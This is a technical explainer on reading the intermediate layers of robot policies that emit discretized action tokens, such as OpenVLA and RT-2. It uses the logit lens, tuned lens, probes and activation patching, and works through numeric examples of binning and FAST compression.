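# The logit lens on robot policies that emit discretized action tokens

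## How a language model comes to output motor commands

The logit lens is a technique for reading the intermediate layers of a language model. A language model ends its computation by multiplying an internal vector by a fixed matrix, which gives a score for every entry in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from a middle layer to show which word the model would have output if the computation had stopped there.

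A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. It is built on a network first trained on images and text. RT-2 (Google DeepMind, 2023) and OpenVLA (Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions, 2024) represent actions as entries in the vocabulary. The matrix that scores words therefore also scores actions, so a researcher can decode a motor command from an early layer in the same way as a word.

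### The forward pass of a transformer

Both policies are transformers. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary and are mostly fragments of words. Llama 2, the language model inside OpenVLA, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For each position in the sequence, the model uses the token's number to look up a starting vector in a table. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers in turn. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector, and the running sum at each position is called the residual stream.

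Each layer adds to the stream twice. First comes attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. For a given position the layer computes a weight for that position and for each one before it, mixes vectors from those positions in these proportions, and adds the mix to the stream. Positions further along get no weight, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. Then comes the feed-forward block, which treats each position by itself. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, write its output as a weighted sum:

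$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector that enters the block, $f_i(x)$ is the activation of the block's $i$-th neuron, and $w_i$ is that neuron's value vector. Only the activations change with the input. Value vectors have the same length as the residual stream, so the logit lens can decode them too.

Both operations work on a normalized copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size. After the last layer, $L$, the model normalizes the stream $h_L$ one final time and multiplies it by the unembedding $W_U$, a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. The result is a list of scores called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

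$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

To write text, the model picks the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs again on the longer sequence.

Images enter the sequence as extra positions. In *OpenVLA* (2024), two pretrained vision networks, SigLIP and DINOv2, each turn the patches of a 224-by-224-pixel image into vectors. The model concatenates the two vectors for each patch, and a small network called the projector maps the result into the space of Llama's token vectors. The patches sit near the front of the sequence, before the instruction, so every later position can attend to them.

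### Turning movements into vocabulary entries

A language model outputs tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the real numbers in a motor command have to be represented as tokens. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown et al., 2023) divides the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal intervals, called action bins, and assigns one token to each bin. Each command has eight parts: a signal that ends the episode, three displacements of the robot's hand, three rotations, and the gripper's extension. One sample output is "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". The 1 is the value of the end-of-episode signal, the 128 is a displacement near the middle of its range, and the 255 puts the gripper at the end of its scale.

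Which tokens stood for the bins depended on the base model. RT-2 has two versions, built on Google's earlier vision-language models PaLI-X and PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so the token for the number 128 stood for bin 128. PaLM-E did not, so Brohan and colleagues overwrote its 256 least frequently used tokens. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes RT-2 as writing its bin numbers as text, which fits the PaLI-X version better. The difference matters when decoding a middle layer, because a number token in PaLI-X keeps its ordinary meaning alongside the motor one. Brohan and colleagues continued to train on web data alongside the robot data, with robot data making up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and about two thirds for PaLM-E.

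The scheme is attractive because it needs no new parameters and leaves the pretrained network intact. Both versions of RT-2 succeeded in an average of 62 percent of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, compared with 32 percent for RT-1, a much smaller predecessor without that pretraining. On familiar tasks the three performed about equally, at 91 to 93 percent. The robot gained knowledge of objects and words from the web data but, as Brohan and colleagues acknowledge, learned no new motions from it.

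RT-2's weights are not public. In 2024 *OpenVLA* listed it among the closed models, with limited visibility into architecture, training and data. The logit lens requires a model's weights, so outside researchers apply it to OpenVLA, whose weights and training code are public, and to similar open models. OpenVLA follows the RT-2 recipe closely, differing mainly in the range that the bins cover.

According to *OpenVLA*, RT-2 divided the range between the smallest and largest values in the training data into bins. OpenVLA instead divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles and clips values outside it, so that outliers do not widen the bins. Suppose that nearly all recorded displacements along one axis lie between −0.02 and 0.03 m, but one demonstration contains a half-metre movement. Each bin would span about 2 mm if the bounds were the minimum and maximum, but only about 0.2 mm if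 they were the percentiles.

OpenVLA represents actions by overwriting existing tokens, as RT-2 did with PaLM-E. Llama's tokenizer reserves only 100 places for new tokens, too few for 256 bins, so OpenVLA overwrites the last 256 entries of the vocabulary, which are also the least used. Each overwritten token keeps its row in the unembedding, and training starts from that row's existing values.

Some VLAs work differently. In π0, which *Physical AI* treats as the reference design, a separate action expert generates continuous movements that never pass through the unembedding.

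### One displacement, there and back

Take the range from above, −0.02 to 0.03 m, and a demonstrated displacement of 0.011 m. OpenVLA first maps the range onto the interval from −1 to 1:

$$a = 2\cdot\frac{0.011-(-0.02)}{0.03-(-0.02)}-1 = 2\cdot 0.62-1 = 0.24$$

Next comes the bin. The paper speaks of 256 bins, but the implementation differs slightly. PyTorch's *VocabTailActionTokenizer*, a component of a widely used machine-learning library that reproduces OpenVLA's mapping, lays 256 evenly spaced *edges* between −1 and 1. That leaves 255 intervals, each 2/255 wide. Counting from 0, the bin is

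$$b=\left\lfloor \frac{0.24+1}{2/255}\right\rfloor=\lfloor 158.1\rfloor = 158$$

(With 256 true intervals the quotient would be 158.72, and the bin would be 158 as well.)

Bin 0, the most negative movement, gets the last token number in the vocabulary, 31999, and each higher bin gets the next lower number, so bin 158 becomes token 31841. In PyTorch, the values −1, 0 and 1 map to tokens 31999, 31872 and 31744, respectively.

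On the way back the token stands for the center of its bin:

$$\hat a=-1+(158+0.5)\cdot\frac{2}{255}\approx 0.2431$$

$$\hat x = \tfrac12(0.2431+1)\cdot 0.05-0.02\approx 0.01108\ \text{m}$$

The robot moves 0.08 mm further than the demonstrator did. In PyTorch's *UniformActionTokenizer*, a simpler version of the same scheme, this rounding error is at most half a bin width, which is about 0.1 mm here. The bound holds only inside the range, because a value beyond the 99th percentile is clipped to that percentile and loses the excess.

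OpenVLA has 256 action tokens but only 255 bin centers, because a value of exactly 1 lies on the last bin edge and gets its own token, 31744. Every displacement clipped from above also gets this token. OpenVLA decodes it to the same center as token 31745, so a switch between the two at some layer does not change the movement.

The middle bin also doesn't necessarily mean no movement. In the example, standing still corresponds to a normalized value of −0.2, which falls on the edge between bins 101 and 102, while the middle of the scale is bin 127. A reader who took every bin below 127 for a backward movement would get the direction wrong for 25 of them. The percentiles also belong to a particular training dataset, so the same token can mean different distances on two robots, and near the zero point even different directions. According to PyTorch, the gripper value is usually not rescaled by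 percentile, and some set-ups round it to fully open or fully closed.

RT-2 and OpenVLA also differ in how they handle invalid outputs. When the prompt asks for a robot action, RT-2 samples only from valid action tokens. OpenVLA's standard decoding has no such filter. It subtracts the token number from the vocabulary size and clips the result to the range of the bins, so an ordinary word fragment would become a movement at the upper end of the scale. Training makes this rare, but the architecture doesn't prevent it, because the softmax assigns probability to word tokens as well as action tokens.

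### Seven tokens for one control step

OpenVLA has no end-of-episode signal, which leaves seven numbers per command: three translations, three rotations and the gripper. It writes them one after the other. At each control step, as Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, describe it, the policy receives one color image and the instruction, with no earlier images. A first pass through the network processes all of this and yields the token for the first translation. The model appends that token and runs again for the second, and so on until it has the gripper token. Written as a probability, with $o$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $u_k$ for the $k$-th action token:

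$$p(u_1,\dots,u_7\mid o,\ell)=\prod_{k=1}^{7}p(u_k\mid o,\ell,u_1,\dots,u_{k-1})$$

On a single consumer graphics card OpenVLA manages about six such steps per second, or some 42 action tokens.

Conditioning each token on the earlier ones lets the model coordinate the axes. If two cups are within reach and the translation tokens move the hand toward the left one, the rotation tokens can turn the hand to suit that cup. The model can't adjust earlier tokens to suit later ones, because it never revises a token once it has output it. The tokens are not ordered by importance. *OAT* (2026), a paper on alternative encodings, points out that per-dimension binning puts the dimensions in a sequence that does not progress from coarse movements to finer ones.

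The residual stream vector at each position produces the next token, so the model predicts the first translation token at the last position of the prompt and the gripper token at the position of the third rotation token. By then the input includes the six earlier action tokens, and some of what a researcher decodes there may simply follow from them.

### What the training rewards

OpenVLA learns by imitation from 970,000 recorded robot episodes. For each recorded step the loss is the cross-entropy of the demonstrator's seven tokens, marked here with a star:

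$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{7}\log p(u_k^{*}\mid o,\ell,u_1^{*},\dots,u_{k-1}^{*})$$

The sum covers only action tokens, not the words of the instruction, and the loss has no term that directly constrains what the middle layers contain. During training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, whereas on the robot it predicts from its own. Training made 27 passes through the data, far more than is usual for language models, and performance on real robots kept rising until the model predicted more than 95 percent of the action tokens in the training data exactly.

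This loss treats the bins as unrelated classes. Suppose the correct bin is 158 and a model gives it a probability of 0.1. If the other 0.9 is on bin 159, the likely error is 0.2 mm, and if it is on bin 20, the likely error is 27 mm. The loss is $-\ln 0.1\approx 2.3$ in both cases.

*E0* (2025), which proposes another kind of discrete policy, defends using a loss that ignores how far a wrong bin is from the correct one. It argues that penalizing near misses less smooths the output too much, while a strict loss makes it more precise. *E0* also argues that separate bins can represent a choice, which I find easier to assess because it follows from the form of the output. When half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a softmax can put half its probability on each side, while a model that outputs one number and learns from squared error will predict the average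 and steer into the obstacle.

*MolmoAct* (2025), which presents another policy with 256 bins, describes a problem with using the leftover tokens at the end of a vocabulary. Bins have an order, but these tokens are effectively unrelated to each other, so the model starts training with a poor set of vectors for its movements. *MolmoAct* instead gives neighboring bins symbols that already resemble each other.

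Training alone seems to supply much of the missing order. Similar images require similar movements, so a network trained to output bin 158 for one image and bin 159 for a nearly identical one is likely to represent the two bins similarly. *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?* (2026) measured this similarity in two kinds of discrete policy. In one, the most similar other bin was a direct neighbor for 88 percent of bins, and in the other for all of them. The similarity faded with distance and reached chance level at about 45 bins. The same paper tested label smoothing, a loss that also gives credit to bins near the correct one, and reports limited gains from adding this sort of structure. These measurements did not include OpenVLA, whose action tokens were originally little-used tokens in the Llama vocabulary. If its bins have a similar local order, a middle layer that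 decodes to bin 150 before a final 158 is probably close to the finished command. A layer that decodes to bin 60 is off by 98 bins, and beyond about 45 bins the similarity would no longer show whether that layer was closer to the answer than one that decodes to bin 20.

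## Reading an intermediate layer as a motor command

A blogger who writes under the name nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, a post about the text model GPT-2. With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the reading is

$$p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The technique uses the model's own normalization and unembedding, so it needs no training. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output, which is a useful check on the code.

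Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write out what the formula omits. If $F_j$ is what layer $j$ adds to the stream, the model's real output is

$$p_L=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell+\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{L}F_j\Big)\Big)$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. A reading at layer 12 of OpenVLA therefore shows what the policy would output if the remaining 20 layers added nothing. The policy never runs this way, and nobody trained it to give good answers if it did.

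In GPT-2 the results were still surprisingly orderly. The first few of its 48 layers often decoded to nonsense. Slightly later layers gave words of the right kind, and the final word often appeared well before the last layer. After "model with 175", the reading was "million" for some layers and then changed to a comma, the model's final output (the correct word was "billion"). Another text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then began the phrase again. The model could have completed it by copying, but "plasma" became the top word only in the very last layers. So a prediction that looks easy to a person can become readable late. According to the post, the activations probably also hold information that no list of vocabulary tokens will show.

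### From words to bins

To read an intermediate layer of OpenVLA, a researcher first chooses a token position. According to *VLA-Trace* (2026), the text after the image patches is "In: What action should the robot take to {instruction}? Out:". Each position predicts the next token, so the researcher reads the first translation at the end of this prompt and the third at the position of the second action token. Reading at the third token's own position would give the first rotation instead. This mistake is hard to notice because both positions give a plausible bin.

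Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a single pass over the prompt and the first six action tokens reproduces the vectors from all seven prediction steps. With 32 layers, this gives 224 readings per control step. The six tokens can come from the policy or from a human demonstrator. If they come from the demonstrator, the readings for the later dimensions show how the policy would continue a movement it might not have started itself.

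Next, the researcher applies the formula to the chosen position and layer, which gives a probability for each of the 32,000 tokens. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of action tokens. Their share of the total is the action-token mass:

$$m_\ell=\sum_{v\in\mathcal{A}}p_\ell(v)$$

A uniform distribution over the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would put 0.8 percent of its probability on the 256 action tokens, so a value near that level is not evidence of a motor command.

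Dividing by the mass gives a distribution over the bins alone, where $v_b$ is the token for bin $b$:

$$q_\ell(b)=\frac{p_\ell(v_b)}{m_\ell}$$

(In OpenVLA the two tokens at the upper end of the scale decode to the same bin center, so their probabilities belong together.) From this distribution the researcher computes the top bin $\hat b_\ell$, which is the bin with the highest probability, and three further quantities:

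$$\bar a_\ell=\sum_b q_\ell(b)\,c_b,\qquad H_\ell=-\sum_b q_\ell(b)\log_2 q_\ell(b),\qquad d_\ell=|\hat b_\ell-\hat b_L|$$

Here $c_b$ is the center of bin $b$, and $\bar a_\ell$ is the expected action, the average of the bin centers weighted by their probabilities. The entropy $H_\ell$ measures how widely the probability is spread over the bins. It is 0 bits when all the probability is on a single bin and just under 8 bits when it is spread equally over OpenVLA's 255 distinct bins. The distance $d_\ell$ is the number of bins between this layer's most probable bin and the one the policy outputs.

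For words, *interpreting GPT* compared middle layers with the final output in other ways, including the rank of the final word in the layer's list and the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Both measures ignore the order of the bins. If a layer ranks the final bin second, its top bin could be next to the final bin or at the other end of the scale. Unlike the rank, the distance in bins distinguishes these cases.

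A small distance means that the action decoded from a layer is close to the policy's final action, which may be wrong. When Belrose and colleagues put wrong examples into the prompts of three language models, the accuracy of the decoded answers peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. To find out whether a robot's middle layers hold a better command than its last layer, researchers also have to measure the distance to a correct action.

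### A worked example with five bins

The following numbers are invented. A policy has only five bins, with centers at −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and a researcher reads one dimension at three layers. Positive values move the hand to the right, negative values move it to the left, and 0 means no movement. (On a real robot the zero point depends on the percentiles of the training data.)

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
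|---|---|---|---|
| Action-token mass | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Renormalized probability of −0.8 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Renormalized probability of −0.4 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Renormalized probability of 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Renormalized probability of 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Renormalized probability of 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Center of the top bin | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Expected action | 0 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
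| Entropy in bits | 2.12 | 1.68 | 1.22 |
| Distance from the final top bin | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The expected action at the middle layer, for instance, is

$$0.05\cdot(-0.4)+0.15\cdot 0+0.45\cdot 0.4+0.35\cdot 0.8=0.44$$

At the early layer, 98 percent of the probability is on words, and even the most probable action token has a probability of only $0.02\cdot 0.40=0.008$. Dividing by 0.02 scales these small probabilities up until they look like an ordinary distribution over movements. A plot of the expected action alone would rise from 0 to 0.60, as if the policy first meant to keep the hand still and then gradually switched to moving it right. Only the mass rules out this interpretation, because every other row in the early layer's column would be the same if the mass were 1 and the proportions between the bins were unchanged.

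The action-token mass $m_\ell$ is easy to overlook, because a program that picks out the action logits before applying the softmax gets $q_\ell$ directly and never computes $m_\ell$. This shortcut can be legitimate at the last layer. RT-2 samples only from valid action tokens, so the renormalized distribution determines the robot's movement. Earlier layers have no such filter, so readers need to see $m_\ell$ alongside every other number.

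The sign of the movement settles at an earlier layer than the bin. The early layer assigns a probability of 0.30 each to leftward and rightward movement. At the middle layer, the probability of rightward movement is 0.80 and that of leftward movement is 0.05, and by the last layer rightward movement has reached 0.95. But the top bin still changes from 0.4 to 0.8 after the middle layer, which doubles the length of the movement. The layer at which the policy's decision appears settled therefore depends on whether the researcher tracks the sign or the bin.

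The expected action can also differ from the action the policy takes. At the last layer it is 0.60, which is not the center of any bin, while a policy that always takes the most probable token would move by 0.8. The gap can be much wider. If a layer puts half its probability on −0.8 and half on 0.8, because the robot could pass an obstacle on either side, the expected action is 0. The entropy is 1 bit, the same as for an even split between 0.4 and 0.8, so it doesn't show how far apart the two likely actions are. The standard deviation does, at 0.8 for the first split and 0.2 for the second.

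Policies with an action expert have no counterpart to the action-token mass. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) adapt the logit lens to such policies by applying the policy's own action readout to intermediate states. They use the results to compare instructions and warn against treating them as calibrated predictions of what the robot will do. The readout returns an action for any vector, including one from a layer with no motor content. In a policy that emits action tokens, probability left on words is a sign that the layer may have no motor content.

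### Why an early layer may be misread

A layer with low action-token mass may still hold motor information in a format that the unembedding cannot decode. *interpreting GPT* describes an imaginary model whose layers each rotate the residual stream before doing anything else. This model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, yet the logit lens would return nonsense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the more general point that the residual stream has no privileged axes, so a change of coordinates can leave the computation unchanged.

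The smallest example I can construct, again with invented numbers and without normalization, has a stream with two coordinates and a vocabulary with three entries. The unembedding rows are (−1, 0) for *left*, (1, 0) for *right*, and (0, 1) for the word *cup*. An early layer holds (0, 1) whenever the robot will move right and (0, −1) whenever it will move left. A later layer rotates these vectors a quarter turn, to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the output is correct.

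At the early layer, the logit lens gives *left* and *right* a score of 0 before movements in either direction. The renormalized reading is therefore 50 to 50, although the vector fully determines the direction of movement. The word *cup* gets a score of 1 before a movement to the right and −1 before a movement to the left, so the action-token mass is 0.42 in the first case and 0.84 in the second. This difference would wrongly suggest that the layer has much more motor content before movements to the left.

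According to *interpreting GPT*, two features of transformers discourage such changes of format. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so coordinates tend to keep their meaning. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. How well the logit lens works varies by model. In the text model GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable readings before layer 21, and the technique also did poorly on BLOOM and OPT 125M. In the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia, they found that the stream's statistics differ more between layers that are further apart, and that they often change sharply at the last layer. A few coordinates with very large values can add to the problem. Normalization rescales the whole vector, so if two coordinates account for most of its length, all the others become small.

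In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top reading was often the *input* token at that position rather than a plausible next token. This failure could be serious for robots, because the input at most positions of interest in OpenVLA is itself an action token. If OpenVLA behaved like these models, an early layer at the position of the first translation token would show a high action-token mass and a confident bin, but both would reflect movement along the first axis when the researcher was looking for the second. Comparing the bin with that of the preceding token would expose this. The reading for the first translation is safer, because the input at its position is an ordinary prompt token.

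Belrose and colleagues also measured a layer's bias toward certain tokens, which it favors whatever the input is. They averaged the layer's readings over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's final outputs over the same texts. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. For comparison, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in their test, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

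In the five-bin example, the early layer's peak at 0 could be a bias of this kind. If the researcher gets the same peak on several hundred varied camera images, the peak is a property of the layer and the unembedding. The apparent progress from 0 to 0.60 then contains no information about this image until the reading departs from the average.

### The tuned lens

To correct for both the format and the bias, Belrose and colleagues insert a small trained step before the unembedding. Their tuned lens multiplies the stream by a matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a vector $b_\ell$, with separate values for each layer:

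$$\tilde p_\ell=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

The vector represents what the later layers add on average, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix converts the layer's coordinates into the last layer's coordinates. In the example with *left*, *right* and *cup*, a matrix that applies the quarter turn would recover the direction perfectly.

Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final output and the reading, while the model's weights stay fixed. In a model with OpenVLA's 4,096 coordinates, each $A_\ell$ has about 17 million entries, whereas a new unembedding would need 131 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues report that a full set of tuned lenses takes less than an hour to train on a machine with eight A40 graphics cards. On the text models they tested, the readings were much less biased than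 the logit lens's and predicted text better.

These gains don't always carry over to other kinds of position. *LatentLens* (2026) trained tuned lenses on about 1.15 million image patch vectors from 2,000 images. Compared with the logit lens, the share of interpretable readings rose by 1.8 percentage points in one of four combinations of language model and image encoder, and fell in the other three. It is also uncertain whether an existing lens can be reused for OpenVLA. Belrose and colleagues successfully applied a lens trained on the language model LLaMA to Vicuna, a chat model made from it. But OpenVLA differs more from its base model, because training gave 256 vocabulary entries entirely new meanings. Ordinary text wouldn't train a lens to read those meanings from early layers, so a tuned lens for OpenVLA should probably be trained on control steps.

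The more serious objection is that a trained matrix can turn other information into what looks like a motor command. Suppose an early layer of a robot policy represents where the cup is relative to the hand, and the robot nearly always moves toward the cup. A matrix trained to match the final output can turn "cup on the right" into high probabilities for the bins that encode rightward movement. The tuned lens would then show a command at a layer where the policy has only located the cup. The reading would predict the movement accurately but would be wrong about when the policy computes it, and the policy might not even use that representation of the cup.

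Belrose and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They train their tuned lens to match the model's own output, not the correct answer, so training does not reward it for extracting knowledge that the output does not reflect. They also ran a causal test at layer 18 of a small Pythia model. They found the directions in the stream that most influenced the lens, erased each one from the model's own computation, and measured how much the final output changed. A direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a strong effect on the lens but a weak one on the model.

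This is good evidence that the lens relied on information the model also used, but I don't think it shows when the policy works out the movement. If a policy steers by the cup's position, erasing that position would change both the tuned lens's output and the robot's movement, so the lens would pass the test even if the policy worked out the movement ten layers later.

The training target matters too, and for a study of the policy's own decisions it should be the policy's output. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six language models long sequences of letters from random processes whose true probabilities they knew, and trained tuned lenses on those probabilities. In most combinations of model and process, the lens predicted the next letter better than the model itself did, so the activations held information that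 the output did not fully reflect. Similarly, a lens trained on demonstrators' movements could predict those movements better than the robot policy's own output does.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a newer correction, the Jacobian lens, which avoids fitting the output. It replaces $A_\ell$ with a matrix that describes how a tiny change in the stream at layer $\ell$ would change the final stream, averaged over 1,000 text prompts. If this matrix were the identity, the result would be the ordinary logit lens. The standard version averages over effects on the current position and all later ones. In OpenVLA, that would mix the effect on one translation with the effects on the rotations and the gripper, so reading a single dimension would require the variant that covers only the current position. Even with the correction, readings from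 roughly the first third of the layers in the paper's language models were noisy and mostly impossible to interpret.

### Probes, attribution and patching

Papers on robot policies often use the logit lens alongside other ways of examining a layer, such as linear probes. A linear probe tests whether a linear map, trained on labelled examples, can recover a chosen quantity from the layer's activations. It bypasses the unembedding, so the quantity need not have a token and could be, for example, the distance to the cup or the true angle of a joint. *PAIR* (2026) uses ridge regression, a linear fit that discourages large weights, to predict the next eight steps of a robot's movement from the internal vectors of its policies. It takes 500 images from training demonstrations and keeps all images from one demonstration in the same part of the data split. Otherwise the probe could do well by recognizing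 a nearly identical moment from the same recording.

A probe with thousands of inputs can find patterns in almost anything, so its accuracy needs a baseline. Balcells and colleagues also trained probes on the same activations with shuffled labels. These probes did very badly, so the main result is unlikely to be explained by the probes' flexibility. The logit lens needs this control less because it doesn't learn from labels. It also finds less than a probe does, because it detects only what already points toward a vocabulary entry.

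Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding to what one component *adds* to the stream, such as a layer or a single attention head, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A researcher uses it to find out how much that component contributed directly to the score of a given bin. It works because the final stream is a sum. Llama's normalization divides the stream by its overall size $s$ and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed factor, which one can include in the unembedding row $w_v$. If $\Delta_c$ is the contribution of component $c$ (counting the starting vector as one), the score of token $v$ is

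$$z_v=\frac{1}{s}\sum_c w_v\cdot\Delta_c$$

The division is exact as long as $s$ keeps its value from the actual run. In the five-bin example, the last layer's logit for 0.8 exceeds its logit for 0.4 by $\ln(0.55/0.40)\approx 0.32$. One attention head might contribute +0.50 to this difference, one feed-forward block −0.30, and everything else +0.12. The logit lens at the same point gives only the running total. Attribution misses indirect influence. For example, a head that copies the cup's position into the stream for later layers to turn into a movement may be indispensable even if it contributes nothing directly to any bin.

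Activation patching changes the computation instead of reading it. The researcher copies an internal state from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. The model normally completes the Colosseum prompt with "Rome", but it answers "Paris" when given a layer-20 vector from the Eiffel Tower prompt. For a robot policy, the two runs could use the same instruction but different images, with the cup on the left in the first and on the right in the second. The researcher copies the vector at the end of the prompt, for example at layer 15, from the second run into the first. If the first translation switches from left to right, that vector was sufficient to redirect the movement in this scene. If nothing changes, the later layers took the cup's position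 from somewhere else, perhaps directly from the image patches.

Copying the whole vector after the last layer always transfers the output, because only the normalization and the unembedding follow. The transfer is therefore not evidence about how the policy works. An informative experiment has to show at which earlier layers and at which positions the transfer begins to succeed.

Lincroft and colleagues say that the logit lens shows what a model represents, while patching shows what it uses. A token ranked first at layer 10 may fall in the ranking after later layers add their outputs. Probes have the same limitation. Jiang and colleagues could recover the requested object from the activations of policies that mostly reached for a different one. Reading an intermediate layer therefore cannot replace an intervention.

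### Words on image patches, bins at action positions

Researchers also use the logit lens to read image patches in vision-language models as words. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) applies it to LLaVA 1.5, which answers questions about pictures and divides each picture into 576 patches. The patch vectors don't correspond to meaningful words when they enter the language model. Over the layers they move toward words for what the patch shows, although nobody trained the model to produce words at these positions. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the probability of a word such as "cat" at each patch to link regions of the picture to concepts.

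A reading from an image patch is descriptive, and it can help explain a robot's mistake, for instance if the patches on a cup decode to "bowl". But OpenVLA discards the last layer's prediction on a patch, so that prediction is no more authoritative than any other layer's and can't serve as a final answer for comparison. At the positions that produce action tokens, the last layer determines the movement, so an earlier layer's distance in bins from the last layer's reading has a clear meaning.

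A researcher could also look for action bins on the image patches, but OpenVLA's patches cannot attend to the instruction that follows them. Their vectors are therefore identical whether the instruction is to lift the cup or to push it away. Any bin decoded from a patch can reflect what robots usually do in such a scene, but not the current instruction.

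## How the choice of action vocabulary changes the reading

In OpenVLA, a decoded token's meaning doesn't depend on the other six tokens. Bin 158 in the earlier example stands for a displacement of about 11 mm. Many other policies use encodings where a single token means much less on its own, and some have no action tokens at all.

One reason is the action chunk, a series of future movements that a policy outputs together. With bins, a chunk takes one token per dimension per time step. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) count 35 tokens for one second of a single arm at five steps per second, and 700 for one second of a two-armed robot that folds shirts at 50 steps per second.

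Such sequences are also hard to learn from. At 50 steps per second, each movement barely differs from the one before, so a policy can reach a low loss by repeating earlier tokens. Pertsch and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict a smooth curve through four given points, with its values discretized into bins. As they raised the sampling rate from 25 to 800 steps per curve, the error grew steeply, until the model copied the first value. A logit lens could easily mislead on a policy like this, since an early layer might decode to the correct bin only because the same axis had that bin one step earlier.

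### FAST: one token for a piece of a whole movement

FAST compresses each chunk of actions before the policy trains on it. It first normalizes each dimension by percentiles, as OpenVLA does. A discrete cosine transform then rewrites each dimension's values over time as a sum of waves, from a constant up to rapid oscillations. Each wave has a coefficient that gives its size. FAST multiplies the coefficients by 10 and rounds them to integers, which turns most of the high-frequency ones into 0. It lists the lowest-frequency coefficient of every dimension first, then the next-lowest, and so on. Finally, byte-pair encoding merges integers that often occur together into single tokens from a vocabulary of 1,024. These steps reduce one second of shirt folding from 700 tokens to an average of 53.

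A small example has one dimension and four time steps, with normalized movements of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. In its standard form the transform is

$$C_k=s_k\sum_{t=0}^{3}a_t\cos\frac{\pi(2t+1)k}{8},\qquad s_0=\tfrac12,\quad s_1=s_2=s_3=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}$$

This gives coefficients of 0.6, −0.315, 0 and 0.022, which become 6, −3, 0 and 0 after scaling and rounding. The first row of the table shows what they decode to, and the other rows show the effect of changing one coefficient.

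| Coefficients | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, −3, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 7, −3, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 6, −2, 0, 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 6, 3, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Changing any coefficient affects all four time steps. Raising the first by 1 adds 0.05 to each step, while raising the second makes the movement start faster and end slower.

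Suppose the vocabulary has one token for the integer 6 and another for the run "−3, 0, 0", so the chunk takes two tokens. The −3 describes the slope of the movement only because one coefficient precedes it. If the first token had covered two coefficients, the −3 would apply to the third wave instead. On a real arm the list alternates between dimensions, so shifting a coefficient by one place would assign it to a different axis. A FAST token therefore has no motor meaning until the policy has emitted the tokens before it, and computing the movement at any single time step requires the whole sequence.

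The action-token mass can still be used with FAST, whose tokens overwrite the least used entries of the vocabulary as OpenVLA's bins do, but the distance in bins can't, because consecutive token numbers need not stand for similar movements. A researcher could instead put a middle layer's top token into the finished sequence, decode the whole chunk and compare the two trajectories. But if the substitute covers more or fewer coefficients than the original token, all the later coefficients change position, and the comparison mostly measures that shift. The first positions are the easiest to interpret because they hold the lowest frequencies, which give each dimension's average movement over the one-second chunk. Pertsch and colleagues put the lowest frequencies first because this made the robots' behavior more stable.

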